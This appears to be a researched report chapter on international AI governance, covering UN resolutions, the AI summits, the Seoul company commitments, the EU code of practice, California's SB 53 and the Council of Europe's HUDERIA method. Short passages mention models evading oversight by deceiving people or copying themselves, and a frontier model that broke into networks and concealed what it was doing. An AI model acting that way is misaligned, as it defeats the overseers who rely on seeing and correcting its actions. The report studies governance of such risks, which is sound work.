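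Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. The Assembly considered them under an agenda item on economic and social conferences, not in its disarmament committee. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in the Security Council Russia had objected to duplicating that work. The United States was also seeking supporters for its own declaration on military AI. Excluding military AI therefore avoided a dispute that could have prevented consensus on both texts. The Council of Europe's treaty also excludes defence.

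### What the Secretary-General's advisers found

Guterres had told the Security Council that he was setting up an advisory board. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the board began work on 26 October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for 12 months. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point.

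The members considered it "a fool's errand" to draw up a complete and lasting list of AI risks. They preferred to ask who is at risk, where, and who should answer for the harm. A welfare office, for example, would start with the claimants rather than the software. This approach resembles an impact assessment and has the same weakness in assessing loss of control, because a harm that could affect everyone at once is hard to describe by looking for the most exposed group.

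The Advisory Body's staff also polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. They asked how concerned each expert was that particular harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The shares who answered "concerned" or "very concerned" included:

| Harm | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
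| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The last two were the only harms on the list that worried fewer than half of the experts. But the question covered only the period to late 2025, so someone who expected a loss of control in 2030 could have answered "not concerned". The experts also came largely from the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology envoy. The poll is reasonable evidence of what such people considered urgent in 2024, but weak evidence of how dangerous they expected AI to become.

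The best-known finding in the Advisory Body's report is that 118 countries had joined none of seven international initiatives on AI rules outside the UN. The seven were the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the Council of Europe's treaty talks, a declaration from the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The 118 countries included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. All 29 states in the Western group had joined at least one initiative.

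The United Nations press release gave prominence to the seven countries that had joined all seven initiatives. That number means little because one of the initiatives was the G7's, which limited the possible total to seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, although it depends on which initiatives were chosen and does not count countries that were involved only through the EU or the African Union. Most of the missing governments had no part in writing the texts that their own regulators might later have to copy.

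Of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the two that mattered most afterwards were a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly research digests on development topics, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The dialogue would bring together governments, companies and civil society twice a year, once mainly to discuss opportunities and once mainly to discuss risks. Governments could also use it to voluntarily report serious AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle.

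The other five were an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Under the plans, the office's staff would support the dialogue, which would begin with "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". This would have given every UN member a chance to discuss the methods that governments and companies were developing for frontier AI.

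### Why the advisers did not propose an agency

Guterres had mentioned the IAEA as a model, and the Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to consider a new international agency. The Advisory Body decided not to recommend one for the time being. Its members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. During the consultations, the Advisory Body also heard that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations for inspectors to check.

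The members also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. The IAEA deals with well-defined processes and specific materials, many of which governments control. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI-based weapons to be neither. The objection is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, since training the largest ones takes costly computing centres. But a finished model is easy to copy, and inspecting computing centres would do little to control copies that had already spread.

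*Governing AI for Humanity* suggested that governments might reconsider creating an international AI agency if there were a prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable" AI systems, if developers deployed systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, or if systems showed signs of superintelligence. The agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states kept their commitments.

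These triggers are much vaguer than the capability thresholds in a developer's safety framework. The Advisory Body did not specify a test for any of them, and member states would decide whether to begin a formal process. It also recognised a weakness in its own advice, which is that AI moves so fast that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge. It therefore recommended that the scientific panel watch for emerging threats. That would help only if the panel could see what was happening inside the companies and governments were prepared to act on its warnings.

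### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the Pact for the Future, a larger agreement. The Compact covers digital subjects from internet access to data. In its section on AI, governments commit to establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

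According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the advisers' recommendations inspired the states that adopted the Compact. But the final report came out in the same month, so diplomats must also have drawn on the interim report and months of consultations. Two ideas from the body's 39 members became government promises. Like the earlier resolutions, the Compact is not binding, but a government that has joined a consensus for a panel will find it awkward to argue later that none is needed.

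States promised less in the Compact than the Advisory Body had recommended. They agreed that the Panel would assess impacts, risks and opportunities, but dropped the timetable of annual, quarterly and emergency reports. They placed the Global Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, as the Advisory Body had suggested, but did not commit to holding two meetings a year or to focusing one of them on risk. They also left the reporting of serious incidents out of the description of the dialogue. This was probably the greatest loss for risk management, because neither Article 35 of the UN Charter nor the Compact gives governments a routine way to tell one another about an AI accident.

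States also left most of the Panel's design, including its membership and working methods, to further negotiations, which ended only in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. They turned two other recommendations into requests for more work, asking Guterres to propose ways to finance AI capacity-building and to submit a plan for an office based on the existing staff of his technology envoy.

### How much of this reaches frontier AI

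The Security Council speeches addressed loss of control more openly than any text states later adopted together. Speakers did not need other states' agreement, so Zhang could call for a pause button without settling who would use it. The closest wording in the March resolution is a reference in the preamble to accidents and malicious actors. In the Compact, governments promise to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems, a phrase that could apply equally to a frontier model or a welfare office's screening software. None of the three adopted texts sets capability thresholds or separate rules for the most capable models.

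The March resolution is broader than the Council of Europe's treaty in one respect. Its advice on managing risks covers design and development, much of which the treaty exempts as research. A government worried about an unreleased model could therefore cite the resolution, but the developer would not be obliged to follow it.

Supporters of a universal forum argue first that it would be more legitimate. People in the 118 missing countries will live with the effects of frontier AI but would have no say in rules written by a few rich states. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI added that red lines will be enforceable only if states everywhere accept them and someone monitors compliance. If only 30 countries banned a dangerous kind of model, a developer could move to a country without a ban.

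One argument against working through the UN is that it was slow. Cleverly promoted Britain's summit in July 2023 and Britain held it that November, while Guterres did not get a promise of a panel until September 2024, and the panel still had no members. Consensus also produces general language. The United States and China could both support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI because the phrase did not require either to stop doing anything. Even the Advisory Body accepted that it was understandable for governments to work in small groups at an early stage, when they were still experimenting.

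The Security Council debate gives some reason to doubt that smaller groups would produce stronger rules. Russia, a permanent member, rejected supranational oversight, while Ecuador wanted a binding international framework and Mozambique was ready to negotiate a treaty if the evidence became serious enough. A group of the leading AI powers would still have to overcome its own members' objections, and it would leave out the states that were asking for more. Small groups have an advantage in technical work, such as designing a test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because the governments involved can hire specialists and deal directly with the developers. They would still need to get the other 160 or so states to trust the result, and by September 2024 the UN had only committed to holding discussions for that purpose.

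## 2023 to early 2026: governments and companies write risk frameworks for frontier AI

A smaller group of governments and companies, rather than the Council of Europe or the UN, wrote the methods that developers now use to manage the risks of frontier AI. They did so through four summits, an EU code of practice and several national frameworks. Their texts, most of which are voluntary, contain much of what the treaty and the General Assembly's resolutions leave out, including capability thresholds and rules for stopping.

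### Four summits

The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mentioned "unintended issues of control", a diplomatic term for loss of control. They set no thresholds and expected national approaches to differ.

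A smaller group without China also agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before release. But by the next summit, three of four developers had reportedly not given Britain's safety institute the early access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, four days after the Committee of Ministers adopted the Council of Europe's treaty. The governments' texts appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate through bodies including the UN and the Council of Europe. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement with the most specific language on severe risk in the summit series.

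The ministers described two kinds of dangerous ability. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The governments planned to work out with companies at what point such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. But when the ministers described their own role in managing risks, they referred to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That wording leaves out a model that only the developer's staff use, much as the treaty's research exception may.

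China took part in the Seoul discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. China and India signed the final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The final statement did not contain the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

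In New Delhi a year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations, and the total soon rose to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), deals mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and does not contain the word "safety". On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

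The United States supported the declaration but not common rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit, as TIME reported. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Companies also made two new promises in New Delhi, neither of which concerns dangerous capabilities. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, they promised to improve how they measure AI's economic use and how they evaluate systems in different languages and cultures.

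The summits therefore gained members while their texts on severe risk became weaker. Many of the newer participants have no frontier developer and care more about access to AI than about a test for dangerous models. The larger membership is only part of the explanation, because American policy also changed with the new president in January 2025 and each host chose its own agenda. Participants last agreed on language about loss of control at the Seoul summit.

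### The Seoul commitments, step by step

On the summit's first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The others came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, France and China, whose only signatory was Zhipu. The British government had added more companies by February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full wording.

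If a company fears that its next model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, it must assess that risk throughout the model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, it should also consider tests by outsiders, such as independent evaluators or its home government.

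The company then sets a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. For example, it might decide that no more than 5% of novices in a controlled study should be able to complete a difficult laboratory task with the model's help. The company has to explain how it chose that figure, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close the model is to the limit. It should also be possible to tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. The commitments do not require a number, so a company could describe a capability in words instead.

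In tests without safeguards, 12% of the novices succeed, so the company has to apply the mitigations it described in advance. It might screen users and train the model to refuse certain requests. It might also protect the model's weights, the numbers that contain what it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. If only 3% of novices succeed with the safeguards in place, and the company has good reason to think the safeguards will keep working, it can continue.

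If the safeguards fail and the figure stays at 9%, the company must not release the model as it is. It should continue development only if it judges that the residual risk will stay below the threshold. Companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce the risk enough. This is the strongest promise in the text. On paper, it goes further than Article 16 of the Council of Europe's treaty because it covers a model still in training.

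This approach is weak because the company chooses the threshold. If it changed 5% to 10%, the same model would pass. The companies said they would take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds they choose. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. A company can withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

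One clause in the commitments that companies signed in Seoul could become important for the Council of Europe and the UN. Under it, thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which a company's home government is party. If states ever agreed on a red line for frontier models, these companies would already have promised to take it into account.

### What companies wrote and later loosened

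The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or do AI research with little supervision.

The companies' frameworks differ most in what they require at the highest risk levels. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, OpenAI would halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until the safeguards met the required standard. Meta would stop development at its critical level and withhold release at the level below. Microsoft would carry out further review and mitigations at both of its upper levels. If two companies found the same ability in their models, one could therefore stop development while the other continued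 with extra precautions.

Only a few frameworks include the harms that concern the Council of Europe most. Nvidia's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent receive little attention. Most of these frameworks would not help a welfare claimant, even if every company followed its framework fully.

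The frameworks have affected what companies do. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. An if-then commitment should work this way when tests are inconclusive. The promise to stop is harder to keep than a promise to add safeguards, because a company that stops loses money and may fall behind its competitors.

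In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its risk framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it publicly.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

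A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, its competitors may reach the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards, in which case the pause will have protected nobody. But if several companies each make this argument about the others, none of them will stop. Governments could solve this problem by requiring every competitor to stop at the same point, which no company can do by itself. Anthropic's new position is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risk stays above the threshold.

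### The EU's code of practice

The EU has come closest to turning these promises into law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished.

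Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice with companies, governments and civil society, and published it in July 2025. Bengio, who was leading the *International AI Safety Report*, also chaired one of the code's working groups on risk.

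The code's safety and security chapter follows steps much like those agreed in Seoul:

- The company writes a safety framework and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. The Seoul signatories had only to publish theirs.
- It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.
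- It defines levels of risk in measurable terms, says which are acceptable and leaves a safety margin for error.
- It goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or keeping it off the market.
- It sends the AI Office a report on the model and, with some exceptions, brings in independent evaluators.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. States had left a similar idea out of the UN's Global Digital Compact in 2024.

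Signing the code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the Act, while a company that refuses must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No leading Chinese developer had signed, but Chinese companies have the same legal duties if they put such a model on the EU market.

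Companies still propose their own thresholds under the code, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can question them, request information and order changes. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer that loosens its policy at home may still have to justify the new version to the Commission.

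Developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may make thresholds based on training computation less effective. A company could train a model just below 10²⁵ operations and still get dangerous results by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which helps if it finds out about them.

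### National frameworks and shared testing

The United States has no federal law of this kind. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report the training of very large models and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary NIST framework remains available. The government still runs its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

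California has filled part of the gap with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places the most duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This requirement extends to unreleased models, which the Council of Europe's treaty may not cover.

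Under California's law, a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company for violating its own framework but does not stop it from adopting a weaker one. The law's future also depends partly on the federal government, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

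Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI. It relies on the AI Security Institute, which needs the developers' agreement to test models before release. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. This non-binding guidance classifies risks, including loss of control, and suggests countermeasures throughout development and use. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance. China also has binding rules that require a security assessment and registration for many public chatbots before launch, but these checks focus more on content than on dangerous capabilities.

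Two international arrangements link some of these systems. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they intended to form a network of safety institutes to share information about models, incidents and tests. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The institutes have since run joint tests, some in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. In late 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

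Under the G7's reporting framework, which the OECD runs, developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, evaluate models and protect data, and the OECD publishes the answers. At least 20 developers had reported by the end of 2025, but the reports vary substantially, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders can use the published answers to compare companies' claims, but not to verify them.

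| Framework | Who it covers | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Companies that signed | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Mainly the company itself |
| EU AI Act (binding) and its code (voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | 10²⁵ training operations or designation; then risk levels that the company sets | The Commission's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases |
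| California's Senate Bill 53 (binding) | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for large companies | The company's own thresholds; critical safety incidents | California's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can seek fines |
| British testing (voluntary) | Developers that cooperate | An agreement to test a model | The AI Security Institute |
| China's Framework 2.0 (guidance) | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | The type and level of risk | Nobody under the framework; regulators check many public services under other rules |
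| G7 and OECD reporting (voluntary) | Developers that choose to report | A reporting round | The OECD publishes answers but does not verify them |

In all of these arrangements, companies provide much of the evidence about their own models. Only the EU both legally requires companies to reduce severe risks from frontier models and has a regulator that can demand changes.

### A shared assessment of the evidence

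The governments at Bletchley also wanted a common scientific basis for their decisions. Bengio's team published an interim report for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The second edition's advisory panel had nominees from 29 nations, including China, and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed.

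Governments do not approve the text. The writers have full discretion over it and make no policy recommendations. For the second edition, they used evidence published before December 2025, which was before the incidents that brought the issue of loss of control before the Security Council. They judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

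The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in risk management. If governments act early, they may write rules that do not work and are difficult to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm first. New abilities can appear within months, while a major law usually takes years. The Council of Europe, for example, took almost five years to get from creating CAHAI to adopting a treaty.

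The paper found that no single safeguard was reliable enough and suggested combining several, an approach called defence in depth. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model, then of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the first, ten past the second and one past the third. But the extra layers add very little if the same trick defeats all three. Developers therefore need to know whether their safeguards fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

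Defence in depth is especially hard for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. The developer cannot recall the model once it is released, so the threshold for releasing it has to be right the first time.

Researchers lack good measures of how common or severe many of the newer risks are, and of how well safeguards work outside the laboratory. They know particularly little about differences between regions, including Africa, Asia and Latin America. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists and companies publish too little. It also seemed too early to judge what the new laws in the EU and California had achieved. Regulators are therefore copying methods from one another before anyone has shown that the methods reduce harm.

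This way of working became a model for the UN. When governments promised a scientific panel in September 2024, they already had an example in the interim report, for which experts from many countries assessed AI without recommending policy. The climate panel that Guterres had mentioned was another example, but governments approve its main summary line by line. The UN's 40-member Panel is closer to Bengio's project, because its experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without recommending policy. The Panel has a stronger claim to represent the world than Bengio's project does, since the General Assembly appoints its members.

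For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team concentrated on new risks from the most capable models and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental damage, partly to complement the Panel. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published that July, is meant to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" more broadly.

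## November 2024 to 2026: the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems

Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires states to assess the risks of AI systems but does not prescribe a method. On 28 November 2024, less than three months after the treaty opened for signature, the CAI adopted a method that governments and companies may choose to use. It is called HUDERIA, from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law" and "impact assessment".

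### Origin and legal status

CAHAI's policy development group had asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline into a working proposal. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) included a template of questions under headings such as human dignity and personal autonomy. For example, an assessor would consider whether people might be unsure if they were dealing with an AI system or a human. Other questions covered how many people an impact would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it. HUDERIA still covers these subjects, but users can choose which parts to apply and in what order.

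The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the whole method as of April 2026. The Methodology describes the process, and the Model supplies question lists and other tools. Only the tools for the first stage, context-based risk analysis (COBRA), were finished. The CAI adopted them at its last meeting in November 2025.

HUDERIA has no legal effect. A ministry can ignore it without breaking the treaty if the state meets Article 16 in another way, and completing it does not prove that the state has complied. Governments were careful about HUDERIA's legal status. The Council of Europe's published edition describes the Committee of Ministers as approving the COBRA resources in February 2026, but the formal decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them.

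The Council has described HUDERIA's relation to the treaty in two ways. According to the preface to the COBRA resources, HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". But in comments to its congress of local and regional authorities, the Council of Europe (2026) called the HUDERIA Model its technology committee's "principal operational instrument" for putting the treaty into practice. The preface probably reflects governments' wish to keep courts and monitoring bodies from treating the guidance as a legal standard. In practice, HUDERIA is the main tool the Council offers officials who have to carry out an assessment.

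### Context-based risk analysis

Suppose a ministry receives 200,000 benefit claims a year and wants to process them with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The agent is built on a frontier model. It reads each file, looks up the claimant's records and approves or refuses the claim. In a test on 5,000 old claims with known answers, it wrongly refuses 100, or 2%. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse 4,000 claims a year, though the true figure could plausibly be between about 3,200 and 4,800 because of chance variation in the sample.

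COBRA begins with scoping. The ministry's team writes down what the agent is for, what data it uses, how much humans intervene, who might be affected and who is responsible for what. The team should include people with and without technical backgrounds.

The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The COBRA resources group them in three lists:

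- **Where the system will be used.** Benefits are a high-impact field, the agent would work nationwide, and many claimants are poor or ill.
- **How developers designed and built it.** The outputs of a large language model are hard to predict or explain, and the training data may not represent the claimants well.
- **How the ministry will run it.** Caseworkers may not understand the agent's limits, or may approve whatever it recommends. The Council of Europe warns that this can create an "illusory" sense of human oversight.

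In this case, the team finds that 40,000 claims come from people who speak the national language as a second language. These claims account for 2,400 of the expected 4,000 wrongful refusals, an error rate of 6%, compared with 1% for the other 160,000 claims.

Next, the team maps the possible impacts using a list of 17 areas of concern, ranging from physical integrity to the rule of law. The area on health and social security specifically includes wrongly denied benefits. A separate list of sectors links access to public benefits to seven of the 17 areas, including privacy, equality, property and children. The error rate therefore doesn't capture all the possible impacts on the 4,000 people. Some will have children, and the agent will have read all their medical records.

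The last part of COBRA is triage, in which the team decides how much further assessment the system needs. A system with no likely effect on anyone's rights can skip the rest. The team also considers HUDERIA's "zero questions", which are about whether to use AI for the job at all. One concerns the marginal risk of introducing AI. The ministry's caseworkers wrongly refuse 1% of claims, or 2,000 a year, so the agent would double the number of mistakes.

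The ministry could reasonably stop here. It continues because caseworkers take ten weeks to decide a claim, while the agent takes a day, and a different design might save most of that time and make fewer mistakes.

### Stakeholder engagement and impact assessment

Stakeholder engagement is optional, and its depth depends on what the risk analysis finds. It has five steps: the team works out who is affected, considers its own blind spots, sets objectives, chooses a way of consulting people and then consults them. The second step, which HUDERIA calls "positionality reflection", is simple in this case because all six members of the team are fluent, salaried and unlikely ever to claim the benefit.

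The team cannot consult the 4,000 people in advance because nobody knows who they will be, so it interviews 40 of the 100 people whose old claims the agent wrongly refused in the test. Ten of them say they would not have appealed. If the 40 are typical, 1,000 of the 4,000 would never get their money. Several second-language speakers had listed relatives abroad as members of their household, and the agent had counted those relatives' wages, whereas a caseworker would usually have phoned to check.

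In the risk and impact assessment, the team first works out how each harm could happen and then judges it by four variables:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is to occur.

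The first three together make up severity. The treaty's negotiators had dropped reversibility from Article 16, but the CAI kept it in HUDERIA.

The CAI's method has no formula for combining the variables, so the ministry invents one. It scores each variable from 1 to 4, where 4 is the worst, and multiplies the scores. It assumes that 5% of the people wrongly refused, or 200 a year, would lose their homes.

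| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months without income (4,000 people) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Loss of a home (200 people) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Theft of claimants' files (up to 200,000 people) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 48 |

Lost income comes first. But if the ministry multiplies only the highest severity score by the probability, lost homes come first with 16, ahead of lost income with 12 and stolen files with 4. Both formulas are compatible with HUDERIA, so two ministries could agree on all the facts about the same agent and still give priority to different people.

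### Mitigation and periodic review

The mitigation plan follows a hierarchy. It is best to avoid a harm, next best to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and last to compensate them. The ministry's plan uses all four:

1. **Avoid.** Caseworkers keep handling the 40,000 claims from second-language speakers while the ministry rewrites the question about households. The agent's 2,400 mistakes in this group disappear. At the caseworkers' usual rate of 1%, they make 400 of their own.
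2. **Mitigate.** For the other 160,000 claims, the agent may approve but not refuse. A caseworker reviews every refusal it proposes and catches three-quarters of the 1,600 mistakes, which leaves 400.
3. **Restore.** Staff phone everyone whose claim they refuse and explain how to appeal, because the interviews showed that many people would not do so unprompted. Successful claimants receive all their missed payments, and the ministry covers rent during an appeal.
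4. **Compensate.** At the earlier rate of 5%, up to 40 people could still lose their homes. The ministry sets aside money to rehouse and compensate them.

The plan reduces wrongful refusals from 4,000 to 800, fewer than half the number caseworkers make today. It also names the person responsible for each measure. Most of the improvement comes from limiting what the agent may do rather than from making the model more accurate. The ministry can set those limits but cannot control the model's accuracy.

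HUDERIA users should keep repeating the assessment until the system is retired, but they set their own timetable and triggers. The ministry decides to repeat its test before every model update and to accept at most 900 wrongful refusals a year. Six months later, the supplier offers a newer model. In the test, it wrongly proposes to refuse 1.5% of the claims the agent handles, compared with 1% for the old model. Caseworkers would miss 600 of these mistakes a year instead of 400, bringing total wrongful refusals to 1,000, so the ministry keeps the old model.

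### Dangerous capabilities before anyone chooses a use

Two months before the frontier model's release, testers at the company that built it discovered that it could break into well-defended computer networks and sometimes concealed what it was doing. The ministry had not bought anything yet, and there were no claims or claimants to assess.

HUDERIA is meant for use by public bodies and private companies throughout a system's life, including during design. The developer could therefore have tried to use it. But the first step is to describe the system's purpose, setting and affected people, and the team would have struggled with this because a frontier model has no single purpose. HUDERIA's 17 areas of concern do not include dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

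The ministry's assessment cannot fill this gap later, because it covers only the agent that sorts claims. Even if the ministry cancelled the contract, the model would be just as dangerous to everyone else.

Developer-level frameworks, including the EU's code of practice, cover this stage. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the code on who inside a company manages systemic risk. Developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. HUDERIA's own guidance on roles and responsibilities was still unwritten when the Council of Europe's new technology committee first met in April 2026.

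### Can a rights-based assessment deal with catastrophic risk?

The main argument against relying on rights-based assessment is that the method starts with a particular use of an AI system and the people affected by it, whereas a catastrophe may come from a use nobody planned and harm people nobody could have identified. An assessor who follows the method carefully may never look for such a risk.

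HUDERIA's triage could also set aside a rare catastrophe that a team had foreseen, because the team may skip the later stages if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, this would let a developer ignore a one in 10,000 chance of an enormous disaster. The ministry's scoring has a related problem. An attack that killed 10,000 people would receive 4 each for scale, scope and reversibility but 1 for probability. Multiplying these gives 64, the same score as for 200 lost homes. A better formula could fix this, but the CAI left the choice of formula to users and gave no specific advice on rare, extreme harms.

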